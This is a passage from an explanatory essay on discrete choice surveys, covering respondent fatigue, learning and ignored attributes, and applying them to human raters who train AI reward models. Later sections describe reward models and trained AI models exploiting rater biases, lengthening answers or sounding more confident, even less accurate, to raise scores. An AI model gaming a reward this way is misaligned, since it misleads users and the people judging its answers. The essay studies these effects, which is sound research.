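| All except both of these groups | 1,723 | 44.20 |
| Only those with no lexicographic, inconsistent or same-position answers | 545 | 37.15 |

The last estimate uses only a quarter of the original sample. It is close to the first estimate, but Hess and colleagues call this a coincidence.

The case for deleting lexicographic respondents is that the logit model assumes people trade attributes off against each other, so it will misrepresent the preferences of those who do not. Each deletion in the Danish data improved the model's fit, the last one greatly. The remaining respondents were also demographically similar to the full sample. Hess and colleagues took this as support for deletion in that survey.

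Better fit is a poor argument for removing people, however, because a model will nearly always fit better without those whose choices it cannot explain, whether or not the estimate becomes more accurate. In two of the Australian samples, where the answers of people who always chose the lowest toll were easy to predict, removing them made the fit worse.

Lancsar and Louviere (2006) argue against deletion in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*. They warn that deleting such responses may remove valid preferences, bias the sample and waste data, and they add that random utility models may be able to accommodate them. Suppose half of all travellers value saving an hour at £6 and half at £20, and no task charges more than £10 per hour saved. The second half will look lexicographic because they will always choose the faster option. Deleting them lowers the average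 value of an hour from £13 to £6, and checking that the remaining sample has similar demographics would not reveal the mistake.

Inconsistent answers are not a clear reason for deletion either. Rouwendal and Blaeij found many in their data and attributed them to incidental mistakes, which the random error in a logit model already allows for.

Lancsar and Louviere have the stronger case against deleting a respondent when the only evidence against her is that she always chose the best level of one attribute. Hess and colleagues would exclude answers only when a researcher can show with reasonable confidence that they do not fit the model, and they call the available ways of showing this rudimentary. Repeating a task later in the survey is one of the better ways, because it does not single out people with strong preferences. In South Yorkshire, 14% of respondents changed their answer to one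 repeated task and 5% to another. But a person who finds two trips equally good may honestly change her mind.

A researcher can also keep all respondents and change the model. Hess and colleagues added a fixed penalty for any road with a toll, to capture drivers who object to tolls on principle. In the second Australian survey, this raised the value that commuters put on an hour of free-flowing traffic, measured against tolls, from 9.57 to 16.90 Australian dollars. In the first survey, it lowered the same value from 17.39 to 15.31 dollars, so the penalty may also have picked up other differences between the roads. In *Allowing for heterogeneous decision rules in discrete choice models*, Hess, Stathopoulos and Daly go further by letting different people follow different decision rules.

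Better questions would remove some of the uncertainty before any modelling. Cairns and van der Pol (2004), in *Repeated follow-up as a method for reducing non-trading behaviour*, point out that people who never trade may not have seen the right trade-offs. A researcher could take the traveller who always chose the faster trip at £10 an hour and offer her the same choice at £15, then £25, then £40. If she switches at £25, she was trading all along, and her value of an hour lies between £15 and £25. If she never switches, she may still be trading, but she would have to value an hour at more than £40, which is harder to believe.

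## Tiredness, practice and the difficulty of the task

A survey gets longer if it offers a traveller a series of higher prices, or if it includes the repeated tasks researchers need to work out which attributes a person ignored. The extra answers are useful only if people keep choosing as carefully as they did at the start. They may get tired or bored, or get better with practice.

### What tiredness and practice look like in the data

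The bus passengers from the first section have weights of −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per euro, so they would pay €12 to avoid an hour of travel. Suppose they get tired and answer more carelessly, which halves the scale parameter. The weights in their later tasks are then −0.05 and −0.25, and they choose bus B, which saves ten minutes and costs €1 more, 56% of the time instead of 62%. But the ratio of the weights is the same, so they would still pay €12 to avoid an hour of travel.

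Suppose tiredness instead makes 30% of the passengers stop looking at fares. In a late task where two buses differ only by €1 in fare, 62% of the attentive passengers and half of the others pick the cheaper one, which is 59% overall. In the logit formula, that share corresponds to a fare weight of −0.35. The time weight is still −0.1, so the estimated value of an hour rises to about €17. Most tests for tiredness check only the scale parameter, so they can miss tiredness that biases willingness to pay.

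Practice should raise the scale parameter, because people make fewer mistakes once they understand the task. It can also change the weights. The economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people discover what they want by choosing repeatedly, an idea he called the discovered preference hypothesis. If he is right, the weights from late tasks are closer to people's real preferences than those from early tasks.

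Many other signs fit both tiredness and practice. A person who speeds up may have stopped reading or learned where to look. A person who focuses on one or two attributes may be tired, or may have worked out which ones matter to her. A person who chooses "neither" or "keep things as they are" more often may have given up, or may have realised that the offers are poor.

### From alarm to reassurance

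The concern about tiredness goes back largely to Bradley and Daly (1994), in *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue*. They gave people up to 16 choices between two options, 13 on average, and the scale parameter fell significantly over the survey, which means the random error in people's choices grew. Researchers have cited this result ever since as a reason to keep surveys short. In 2010, Brownstone and others reviewed passenger forecasts for California's planned high-speed railway and even suggested that models are unreliable if they leave out this growing error.

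Later results were mixed. *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments* (Savage and Waldman, 2008) compared people who answered a survey about high-speed internet by post with people who answered it online. The postal group answered consistently throughout, but the online group's answers got worse.

Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, list more than a dozen studies of tiredness in surveys, most of which found none, or even some learning. In a 16-task survey by Bateman and others (2008), the last task produced the most reliable answers and the middle of the survey the least reliable. Bech and others (2010) gave different people 5, 9, 13 or 17 tasks. People with nine tasks answered less randomly than people with five, and people with 17 slightly more randomly. Brazell and Louviere (1996) gave people up to 96 tasks and suggested the scale parameter rises at first and falls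 later.

Daly, who had helped to raise the concern about tiredness in 1994, then tested it with Hess and Hensher on five surveys from four countries. Each respondent saw the tasks in a different random order. If everyone got the easiest task first, their answers would seem to deteriorate even if nobody tired. The table gives the scale parameter in the last task relative to the first, estimated with ordinary logit models, for the four surveys with the clearest comparison.

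| Sample | People | Tasks | Scale in last task (first task = 1) | More than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta drivers, first sample | 1,563 | 8 | 1.00 | No |
| Atlanta drivers, second sample | 1,146 | 8 | 1.17 | Yes |
| Atlanta drivers, third sample | 1,110 | 8 | 1.23 | Yes |
| Rail safety survey | 397 | 15 | 1.61 | No |
| Danish commuters | 472 | up to 8 | 1.21 | No |
| Other Danish travellers | 1,725 | up to 8 | 0.61 | Yes |
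| Sydney commuters | 237 | 16 | 1.34 | No |
| Other Sydney travellers | 205 | 16 | 1.09 | No |

The fifth survey, in which 304 commuters in Sydney, Australia, each completed 16 tasks, showed some sign of learning and none of tiredness. The commuters' choices became easier to predict as they went on. When Hess and colleagues fitted a separate model to each task, the typical probability it gave to the chosen option, out of three, rose from about 45% in the first task to 51% in the last.

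Only the Danish non-commuters ended with a clearly lower scale parameter than they started with, and tiredness does not explain it. Their scale parameter fell from 1 to 0.35 between the first task and the second, then rose again. In the first task, unusually many people chose the option on the left, and travel time had no detectable effect on their choices. The model could adjust only one number for each task, so it represented these predictable choices as a high scale parameter, which made people who were barely reading the first task look like the most careful respondents.

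First tasks differ from later ones in other surveys too. Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015) report in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments* that the first choice gave different values and a different scale parameter in the data from *Learning and fatigue effects revisited* (Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene, 2014). Carlsson and others (2011) suggested that people find the first choice the hardest. A practice task left out of the analysis would be an easy precaution.

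### Do the weights change as well?

Letting the scale parameter vary from task to task changed estimates of what people would pay to save time by less than 4%. In the first Atlanta sample, the estimate fell from $11.45 an hour to $11.44. Hess and colleagues take this as evidence that differences in scale do little harm, but it offers only limited reassurance because a change of scale largely cancels out of these values anyway.

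Their separate models for each task are a stronger test because they let every weight change independently. In eight of the nine samples, the separate models fitted significantly better than a model in which only the scale parameter could vary. So the weights did change, but mostly without a pattern. The Sydney commuters became more sensitive to running costs as the survey went on, while those in the other Australian survey possibly became less so. In the rail safety survey, travel time, cost and accidents all gained weight, by different amounts.

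Willingness to pay rose during the survey more often than it fell. It would rise if tired respondents stopped looking at prices, but Hess and colleagues suggest that people were reluctant to pay at first and then learned how the trade-offs worked. It is impossible to tell from the choices alone which explanation is right. However, the weight respondents gave to cost grew in some samples, which is evidence against the idea that respondents in general stopped looking at prices.

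The surveys also give little support to the idea that tired people fall back on a default option. In several samples, the constants that capture a general liking for one option shrank as the survey went on. People seem to have relied on defaults more when they were new to the task.

### Why the early result was different

The 1994 survey used an unusual design in which each person had their own set of nine options and saw random pairs from it until their answers implied a complete ranking. The same options could therefore appear repeatedly, which Hess and colleagues give as a possible reason for boredom.

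The later pairs were probably also harder. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, a survey meant to rank the options can skip comparing A with C. It can't skip pairs that are next to each other in the person's ranking, because no other comparison reveals their order. As the easy comparisons drop out, close calls make up more of the remaining pairs, and people who find close calls confusing will seem to be getting tired.

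How people take the survey may also matter. Interviewers conducted three of the five surveys in the 2012 study, which may have kept people attentive, whereas the decline that Savage and Waldman found was among people answering alone on a computer. However, the rail safety survey was also online, and its scale parameter did not fall over 15 tasks.

None of the five surveys had more than 16 tasks, so the reassurance does not extend to much longer ones.

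### A minority may change

A few people can tire badly without it showing in the average. Campbell and colleagues looked for such people in a survey that asked 624 people from Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland how much extra tax they would pay to save rare fish in Lough Melvin, a lake on the border. Each person made 16 choices between two conservation schemes and doing nothing.

In a model that treats everyone alike, the scale parameter was 12% lower in the last four tasks than in the four before, which suggests mild tiredness. The researchers then used a latent class model with seven classes, which differ in whether people's weights or scale parameter changed and when. About 66% of people belonged to the class in which nothing changed. Another 12% differed only in the first eight tasks, and about 20% differed in both the first eight and the last four. Fewer than 2% differed only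 in the last four, so hardly anyone showed signs of tiredness without also showing signs of learning.

About 12% of people had different weights in the last four tasks. They gave no detectable weight to the number of fish saved and roughly 60 times the usual weight to cost, so they would nearly always have picked the cheaper scheme. This looks like tired people taking a shortcut by deciding on price alone.

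Another possible explanation is that the model classified some people with strong, stable feelings about cost as people who learned and then tired. The model let people differ in how much they valued the fish, but it gave everyone the same cost weight except in the classes whose weights changed. Someone who always picked the cheaper scheme would fit that common weight badly and would fit better in the class whose weights changed twice, because its cost weight is very large in 12 of the 16 tasks.

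The classes with a changing scale parameter raise the same suspicion. Their estimated scale parameter was at least 15 times as high in the early tasks as in the middle ones, so their first answers contained almost no error. If these people had been learning, their early answers would have contained more error than their middle ones. The true share of people who chose consistently could well be higher than two thirds.

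The correction also raised the estimated value of saving one species from about €25 to about €40. Campbell and colleagues prefer the higher figure because the model that produced it fits best and implies that fewer than 2% of people would pay a negative amount, compared with 10% to 20% in the other models. But if choices that the model attributes to tiredness actually reflect a strong dislike of paying, the lower figure may be better.

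### Longer lists and more options

The amount people have to read in each task seems to matter more than the number of tasks they have done. In Spinks and Mortimer (2016), *Lost in the crowd?*, 32 people at an Australian university chose between a conventional medicine, a complementary one and neither, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each of the eight tasks listed three to eight attributes. Half the participants started with the shortest lists and half with the longest, which separated the effect of tiredness from that of long lists.

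The table shows how many participants looked at every attribute at least once, for at least one of the medicines.

| Attributes shown | Medicine for | Participants who looked at all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Joint pain | 100% |
| 3 | Insomnia | 88% |
| 4 | Joint pain | 100% |
| 4 | Insomnia | 78% |
| 5 | Joint pain | 63% |
| 6 | Insomnia | 56% |
| 8 | Joint pain | 53% |
| 8 | Insomnia | 50% |

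A longer list gives participants more chances to miss something, which alone would lower these percentages. But participants also more often missed the attributes that appeared in every task: who recommended the medicine, its side effects and where to buy it. On average, they missed each of these about 2% of the time when the task had three or four attributes and 7% of the time when it had five or more.

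The effect levelled off as the lists grew. In the study's regression, people missed 0.3 more attributes when the list grew from three to four, but almost no more when it grew from seven to eight. The sharpest change came at five attributes, where the tasks first included a realistic product label. The amount of text may therefore have mattered as much as the number of attributes.

The study found little sign of tiredness. Seeing the long lists first or last made no detectable difference to how much people missed. People with appointments after 5.30 pm missed about half an attribute more per task, but this result depended on the researchers' cut-off for a late appointment. Participants spent longest on their first task and then sped up sharply.

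In *Eye tracking to explore attendance in health-state descriptions* (Selivanova and Krabbe, 2018), ten participants compared seven pairs of health conditions and took longer when the two were similarly severe. The time per task showed no general trend from first to last, although the last two tasks went faster than their difficulty would suggest. With only ten participants, this is weak evidence either way.

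Adding options has a similar effect to adding attributes. Grebitus and Roosen (2018), in *Influence of non-attendance on choices with varying complexity*, ran two eye-tracking experiments in the United States, with 109 and 117 participants. People ignored significantly more attributes when they had more options, and they also ignored whole options. Accounting for what people had ignored changed the estimated weights more in the complex experiments. The researchers recommend offering two options instead of four.

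### Taste or display?

These experiments help show whether people ignore an attribute because they don't care about it, which researchers could not tell from choices alone. Someone who doesn't care where a medicine is sold should skip that line on both short and long lists. If she reads it on the short list but skips it on the long one, the length of the list is the more likely reason. In interviews, most of Spinks and Mortimer's participants said that all the attributes could have been relevant to their decision.

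The argument has exceptions. A new attribute can make an old one redundant, as when a patient learns enough about side effects from a warning on the label. Another exception is Hensher's Sydney commuters, who reported ignoring total cost far more often on the shortest list than on longer ones. But they were reporting from memory, and different commuters saw different lists, whereas the eye-tracking study followed the same people from short lists to long ones.

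When the display affects which attributes people ignore, a weight of zero is little evidence of what they want. A health service that used that weight to decide how much to spend on warning labels would be basing the decision on how the survey happened to be laid out.

Most participants were also inconsistent. Only 10 of the 32 missed the same share of the attributes in every task. In simulations by Mariel and his co-authors, this kind of scattered ignoring biased every weight.

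### Reminding people to pay attention

If people skip attributes to save effort, asking them to pay attention might help. Kassie, Zeleke and colleagues (2022), in *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics, preferences*, tested this with 960 farming households in Ethiopia. Each household made 12 choices between livestock markets that differed in the fee per sheep sold and in facilities such as sheds, water troughs and a veterinary clinic. After the sixth choice, the interviewer said that some earlier respondents had not paid attention to all the services and that the researchers expected people to consider them all.

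In a latent class model that allowed people to ignore one attribute, the share who ignored the fee fell from 77% before the reminder to 49% after it. In a second model, which also allowed people to ignore two attributes, the share who considered every attribute rose from 6% to 18%. The paper's text describes this as a rise from 0.6% to 18%, but the 0.6% comes from the first model, where that share stayed below 1% both before and after the reminder.

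Other figures in the study suggest a much smaller effect. If the share of people who considered the fee had risen from 23% to 51%, the average fee weight should have roughly doubled, but in the ordinary logit model it went from −0.07 to −0.08. Willingness to pay fell for six of the eight facilities, as expected if more people considered the fee, but only two of the changes were even marginally significant. The value of a water trough fell from 5.95 to 4.85 birr per sheep, and that of a toilet without a cleaner from 3.53 to 1.97.

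The latent class models used a single fee weight for everyone who considered the fee, so they probably classified many households that cared only a little about it as ignoring it. A slight increase in how much these households cared about the fee could have moved many of them into the class that considered it.

It is also hard to attribute any of these changes to the reminder, because every household heard it at the same point and its effect is mixed up with that of six tasks' worth of practice. The livestock markets in the study areas had almost none of these facilities, so the households had plenty to learn. Respondents may also have given the fee more weight because an interviewer had told them what the researchers expected.

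### Raters who compare answers all day

The same two kinds of change would affect a reward model differently. If tired raters only become more careless, the differences between scores shrink, but the better answer still tends to get the higher score. But if all the raters see the medical questions last, the scores of the medical answers will be too close together, as in the careless batch in the first section.

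A change in what raters pay attention to does more damage. Suppose again that the longer answer is also the more accurate one in 70% of pairs, and that a rater picks the more accurate answer all morning and the longer one all afternoon. Over the day, his choices match accuracy 85% of the time, the average of 100% and 70%, and they match length equally often. A reward model trained on his choices could therefore fit them just as well by scoring answers on length as by scoring them on accuracy.

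The surveys in this section are an imperfect guide to how likely this is. Most had no more than 16 tasks, whereas a rater who spends five minutes on each pair of answers gets through 96 pairs in an eight-hour day, as many as in Brazell and Louviere's experiment. Two long answers also take more effort to read than a list of eight attributes. But raters may do the work for months, which gives them far more time to learn. Practice can make them better at finding errors, or just quicker at judging answers by their appearance.

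A company could check its own raters with the methods that economists use. It would show each rater the pairs in a different random order, record each pair's position, and estimate how much length affects choices in early and late comparisons separately. Length is easy to measure, so the company could see whether raters increasingly preferred longer answers. It could also repeat some of the morning's pairs in the afternoon to see whether raters had become less consistent.

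Time spent on each pair is weaker evidence, because practice and carelessness both make people faster. The Danish travellers' preference for the left-hand option in their first task is a reason to randomise the side each answer appears on and to leave each rater's first few comparisons out of the training data.

The experiments on difficulty suggest changing the rating task itself. Ranking four answers at once yields more comparisons than judging two, but raters may skip parts of each answer or whole answers, as participants did in the laboratory. Paying per comparison rewards raters for reading less. Reminders cost little, and a company can test whether they work by giving them to a random half of its raters. The Ethiopian study had no such comparison.

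## Raters' preference for long and formatted answers

A company that checks its raters' choices will probably find that they choose the longer answer more often. People often merge this observation with two further claims, that length itself causes the choice and that reward models exaggerate the tendency. Each claim needs its own evidence. Raters could favour long answers only because long answers tend to be better, and training could exaggerate even a sound preference.

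### How often raters choose the longer answer

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 public datasets. They interpreted this as a bias in human labelling, but the evidence is weaker than it appears because some of the datasets overlap and humans didn't rate all of them. The AI model GPT-4 rated the answers in one dataset, UltraFeedback, and two others reuse its data: one is a refined version of UltraFeedback, and the other is a collection of 700,000 comparisons that includes it.

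Average lengths also don't show how often raters choose the longer answer. Suppose a rater chooses the longer answer in five of ten pairs. If those five answers are each 100 words longer than the rejected ones, the chosen answers will be 40 words longer on average even if the other five are each 20 words shorter.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) analysed 49,865 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. The preferred answers averaged 192 words, 20% more than the average of 160 for the others. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also describes the length bias in human preferences as consistent but modest, and finds that length alone cannot separate chosen answers from rejected ones.

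Experts also tend to choose longer answers. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 comparisons of medical answers from more than 700 clinicians, and the preferred answers were systematically longer.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write excellent, good and intermediate answers to 30 legal tasks, then had 51 lawyers compare them. The lawyers preferred the better answer in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons. The better answer was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so the lawyers chose the longer answer about two thirds of the time. It isn't possible to tell from these figures whether they were responding to quality or length.

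### Does length cause the choice?

To find out, Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent answer and had the AI model rewrite the weaker one so that it was longer than the excellent answer by about as much as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 900, the new version had about 2,100. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again.

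The longer answer won 70.3% of the time when it was meant to be better and 56.3% when it was meant to be worse.

The logit formula turns these shares into weights. Let $b$ be the value of being the better answer and $l$ the value of being the longer one:

$$b + l = \ln\frac{0.703}{0.297} \approx 0.86, \qquad b - l = \ln\frac{0.437}{0.563} \approx -0.25$$

Solving the equations gives about 0.30 for $b$ and 0.56 for $l$, so length counted for nearly twice as much as intended quality. Yang and colleagues do a similar calculation directly with the percentages and associate 66% of the excellent answers' original advantage with length. Their estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 44% to 94%.

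Both calculations assume that the new version differed from the old one only in length. But the AI model could have used the extra words to cover more legal points, which would be a good reason to prefer the new version. The 0.56 is therefore the combined value of length and anything else that changed with it.

In the original comparisons, the size of the difference in length had little effect on how often the lawyers chose the better answer. They chose it 64% of the time when the two answers differed by less than about 340 words, and 66% when they differed by more than about 960. Yang and colleagues think the lawyers may have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was.

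Hu and colleagues also tested people. They asked GPT-4 to answer 805 requests normally, concisely or in detail, and 25 professionals and researchers in the technology industry compared the results. In one test, they compared each concise or detailed answer with GPT-4's normal answer. In the other, they compared it with an answer of roughly equal length, which GPT-4 had written to fit the same 200-word range.

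| GPT-4's instruction | Wins against normal answers | Wins against answers in the same length range |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |

Matching the lengths roughly halved each result's distance from 50%, so length and the features that accompany it explain about half of the raters' preference here. But the length ranges are wide. The comparison answers in the shortest range averaged 146 words, and many concise answers may have been much shorter.

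### Longer answers may be better

Hu and colleagues call length a superficial factor and argue that raters mainly value the information in longer answers. This is plausible for many requests. Someone who asks how to contest a parking fine may need the deadline, the address and the exceptions, and an answer that includes all three will be longer. Yang and colleagues make the same point about legal work, where quality often depends on covering unusual cases and drawing careful distinctions.

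But information doesn't grow in proportion to length. Hu and colleagues measure information by entropy, which is roughly how hard a text is to predict. GPT-4's longest set of answers had, on average, more than six times as many words as its shortest set, but only 26% more entropy. Entropy is a poor measure of usefulness, because a false or irrelevant sentence can be as hard to predict as a helpful one.

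Besides choosing between answers, the clinicians scored each one from −2 to +2, with a negative score meaning a clinically meaningful problem. They gave negative accuracy scores to 24% of the shorter answers and 50% of the longer ones. Length may not have caused the errors, since harder questions may have produced longer answers, but it is still unsafe to assume that extra words are correct.

Among short answers, the AI models that clinicians preferred tended to be the more accurate ones, with a rank correlation of 0.62, but among long answers the correlation was 0.01. This is weak evidence that clinicians find accuracy harder to judge in long answers, because the comparison covers only about a dozen models, which did not all answer the same questions.

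### Ignored accuracy or a tie-break?

Raters who ignore accuracy can seem to like length, as the first section explained, but so can a careful rater. Suppose again that the longer answer is the more accurate one in 70% of pairs. A rater who always picks the more accurate answer then picks the longer one 70% of the time. If the researcher has recorded only length, the logit model will estimate a weight on being longer of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, although this rater doesn't care about length. Recording accuracy as well would correct the mistake.

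Elhassan and colleagues had clinicians choose between two answers and score both for accuracy. In about 5,160 comparisons, the chosen answer had the higher accuracy score 61% of the time, the same score 37% of the time and a lower score 2% of the time. Clinicians who ignored accuracy would have chosen the less accurate answer more often. The pattern looks more like a lexicographic rule, in which accuracy comes first and other features, perhaps including length, break ties.

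There are two reasons to doubt this reading. A five-point scale is coarse, so two answers can get the same score even if one is somewhat more accurate. A clinician who already liked an answer may also have scored it generously, which would make her choice look better justified than it was.

The same study compares how well different features predict the clinicians' choices, on a scale from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect prediction). A model using scores for accuracy and harmlessness reached 0.55. A model using length and the clinicians' scores for clarity and completeness reached 0.59, and one using all features reached 0.73. The two groups of features overlap in most of what they predict.

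Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness surface features and conclude that they influence preferences slightly more than safety does. Calling completeness a surface feature is odd in medicine, where leaving out a warning can harm a patient. The calculation also doesn't isolate length, so it can't show how much clinicians value length for its own sake.

### Separating detail from padding

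A better experiment would vary length, detail and accuracy independently, as a good bus survey varies time and fare. The researcher would start with a short, correct answer and write three longer versions, all the same length. The first would add only padding, such as repetition and general remarks. The second would add true, relevant detail, and the third would add false detail that sounds relevant. Experts with enough time would check every version before raters saw it.

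Each rater would then compare the short answer with one of the longer versions. The table shows what three kinds of rater would choose.

| Rater | Padding added | True detail added | False detail added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants detail and checks it | Short | Long | Short |
| Wants detail but doesn't check it | Short | Long | Long |
| Picks the longer answer | Long | Long | Long |

All three raters agree when the extra detail is true. If most long answers in ordinary ratings data add true detail, few comparisons in that data will distinguish the raters.

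*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) used a related idea to test AI judges, which are AI models that compare answers in place of people. The more informative answer was misleading in 32% of the original pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, the judges' accuracy dropped to slightly above chance. The judges apparently relied on detail as a sign of correctness, like the rater in the middle row, though people may or may not do the same.

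### Lists, bold text and emojis

Zhang and colleagues found that preferred answers in the Chatbot Arena votes contained bold text, lists and exclamation marks more often than rejected ones. They found no human preference for emojis or links.

These raw comparisons don't separate formatting from length. For example, 18.5% of preferred answers contained an exclamation mark, compared with 15.8% of rejected ones, a relative difference of 17%. But the preferred answers were 20% longer, so length alone could explain the difference. Preferred answers may also come from better AI models that happen to use more formatting.

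Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of formatting by pairing answers that had a particular feature with copies that lacked only that feature. They showed 200 pairs for each feature to GPT-4 Turbo and six other AI systems that score or compare answers. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs, the version with emojis in 86.8% and the version with a list in 75.8%. Showing the same pairs to people would directly test whether formatting affects human raters.

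A preference for formatting is not always a mistake. Someone repairing a bicycle can follow numbered steps more easily than a solid paragraph, and a rater who prefers the list for that reason is judging something that matters to the reader. But a list adds little to a one-sentence answer. An experiment should therefore include requests where formatting helps and requests where it doesn't.

### Do AI judges like length more than people do?

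Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 prefers most of these features more strongly than people do. In a dataset judged by GPT-4, the preferred answers were 36% longer than the rejected ones, compared with 20% in the Chatbot Arena votes. But the two datasets contain different requests and answers, so the difference in judges may not explain the gap.

Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 and people judge the same answers, which is a fairer comparison. GPT-4's concise answers beat its normal ones 16.0% of the time when GPT-4 judged and 10.8% when people did. Its detailed answers beat the normal ones 65.8% and 61.6% of the time. Going from concise to detailed raised the win rate by about 50 percentage points with either kind of judge. When two other AI models wrote the answers, people's preference for detail was at least as strong as GPT-4's. These results give little support to the idea that people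 like length less than AI judges do.

More recent AI judges still favour longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges ranked medical answers. Answers twice as long ranked about 1.3 places higher in one set of questions and between 1.7 and 3.0 places higher in a set of longer conversations. The comparison controlled for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position, but the longer answers may still have been better.

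### How training exaggerates a preference

Training can turn a mild preference for length into a strong tendency to write long answers, even if the reward model matches the raters' preferences exactly. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The reward model should then score the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Developers use these scores to train an AI model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best result under such a penalty:

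$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the model wrote answer $y$ to request $x$ before training, $\pi^*$ is the probability after training, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, a score advantage of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 58. A model that wrote the longer answer half the time before training would write it 98% of the time afterwards, although raters chose the shorter answer 40% of the time.

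A reward model can also rely on length more than the raters did. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found signs of this in three datasets. In all three, the longer answer won only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the reward models' scores correlated with length at between 0.55 and 0.72. The correlation was highest for WebGPT, a set of human ratings of long answers to questions. Its reward model correctly predicted only 61.5% of human choices, so it had apparently learned little about what else people liked.

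Training with that reward model lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the improvement in score remained. For a dataset of artificial conversations 27% remained, and for one of technical questions 53% did.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a simple formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. The table shows how often answers from the model trained this way beat those from the untrained model. It also includes a version in which the untrained model wrote eight answers and the researchers kept the longest.

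| Dataset | Trained with the reward model | Trained on length alone | Longest of eight untrained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Artificial conversations | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Rewarding length alone worked about as well as the learned reward. But AI systems judged the answers in place of human raters, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these systems may themselves favour long answers. Length also can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens, but won less often than answers from the model rewarded for length, which averaged 118. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the original model led the trained model to write more descriptive answers instead of repetitive ones.

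Hu and colleagues found a smaller role for length in a different kind of training, in which the model learns directly from comparisons without a separate reward model. This training lengthened their largest model's answers from 184 to 267 words on average. The model's win rate rose by 8.3 percentage points against GPT-4's normal answers and by 7.0 points against answers of matched length. Most of the gain therefore remained when lengths were matched, though GPT-4 was again the judge. For the smallest model, matching lengths reduced the gain from 4.7 points to 3.2.

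They also tested ten reward models on GPT-4's concise, normal and detailed answers. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest, and people ranked them in the same order. Under the logit formula, the average scores imply that a concise answer would beat a normal one about 11% of the time and a detailed answer would beat a normal one about 70% of the time. The human figures were 11% and 62%. This comparison is rough because the ten models use different scales, but it suggests that the models exaggerated people's preferences only a little.

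A reward model can learn to prefer formatted answers from a few examples. Zhang and colleagues removed every comparison containing bold text from a dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred the bold version in 57.5% of otherwise identical pairs. When they added about 500 comparisons (0.7% of the data) in which the bold answer always won, the figure rose to 88%.

The reward model's training data contained no other comparisons with bold text, so nothing in it contradicted those 500 pairs. The 88% also doesn't measure how much bold text raises an answer's score. When two answers are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus for bold text decides which one scores higher. A reward model could score the bold version higher every time and still give a higher score to a plain answer that is slightly more accurate.

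In a 2026 study, Lamparth and colleagues tried to suppress the preference for length by training a small AI model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less often correct on open factual questions. When the model was trained without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy did not change. With the penalty, longer answers no longer raised the score, so training evidently raised it partly through more confident wording.

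## Confident tone, and how much raters read and check

A rater can see that an answer is long or neatly formatted without reading it. They have to read a few sentences to notice a confident tone, and may have to read the whole answer and search the web to find a factual error. How much raters read therefore limits which of these features can affect their choices.

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 people online and blurred all the text they had to judge. Raters moved the mouse over the request and the two answers to reveal a few words at a time, which let the researchers record what they read without an eye tracker. Each person judged ten pairs from a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

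A word counted as read if the mouse rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By this measure, raters read 59% of the request and 55% of the answers. These figures understate how thoroughly they read, because even careful readers pass quickly over words like "the".

Raters skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answers they rejected and 15.6 in the ones they chose, mostly near the end. This count must use a looser definition of reading than the 55% figure does, since leaving 45% of a typical answer here unread would mean skipping about 60 words.

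### Does skipping cause the rejection?

De Langis and colleagues conjecture that raters often recognise the weaker answer early and stop reading it. If so, skipping does little harm. But a rater may also reject an answer because she never reached useful advice in its last paragraph.

Some of the difference in skipped words could arise after the decision. Raters went back to the answer they chose in 38% of cases and to the one they rejected in 25%. Among those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last, which looks like a final check. Re-reading picks up words missed the first time, so it would lower the number of skipped words for the chosen answer.

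The difference is also only six words. Raters skipped nearly 16 words of the answers they liked, so most of the skipping happened whether or not they liked the answer.

Researchers could separate these explanations by putting the same serious error near the start of an answer for half the raters and near the end for the other half. If the answer lost fewer votes when the error was near the end, raters' skipping would be changing their choices.

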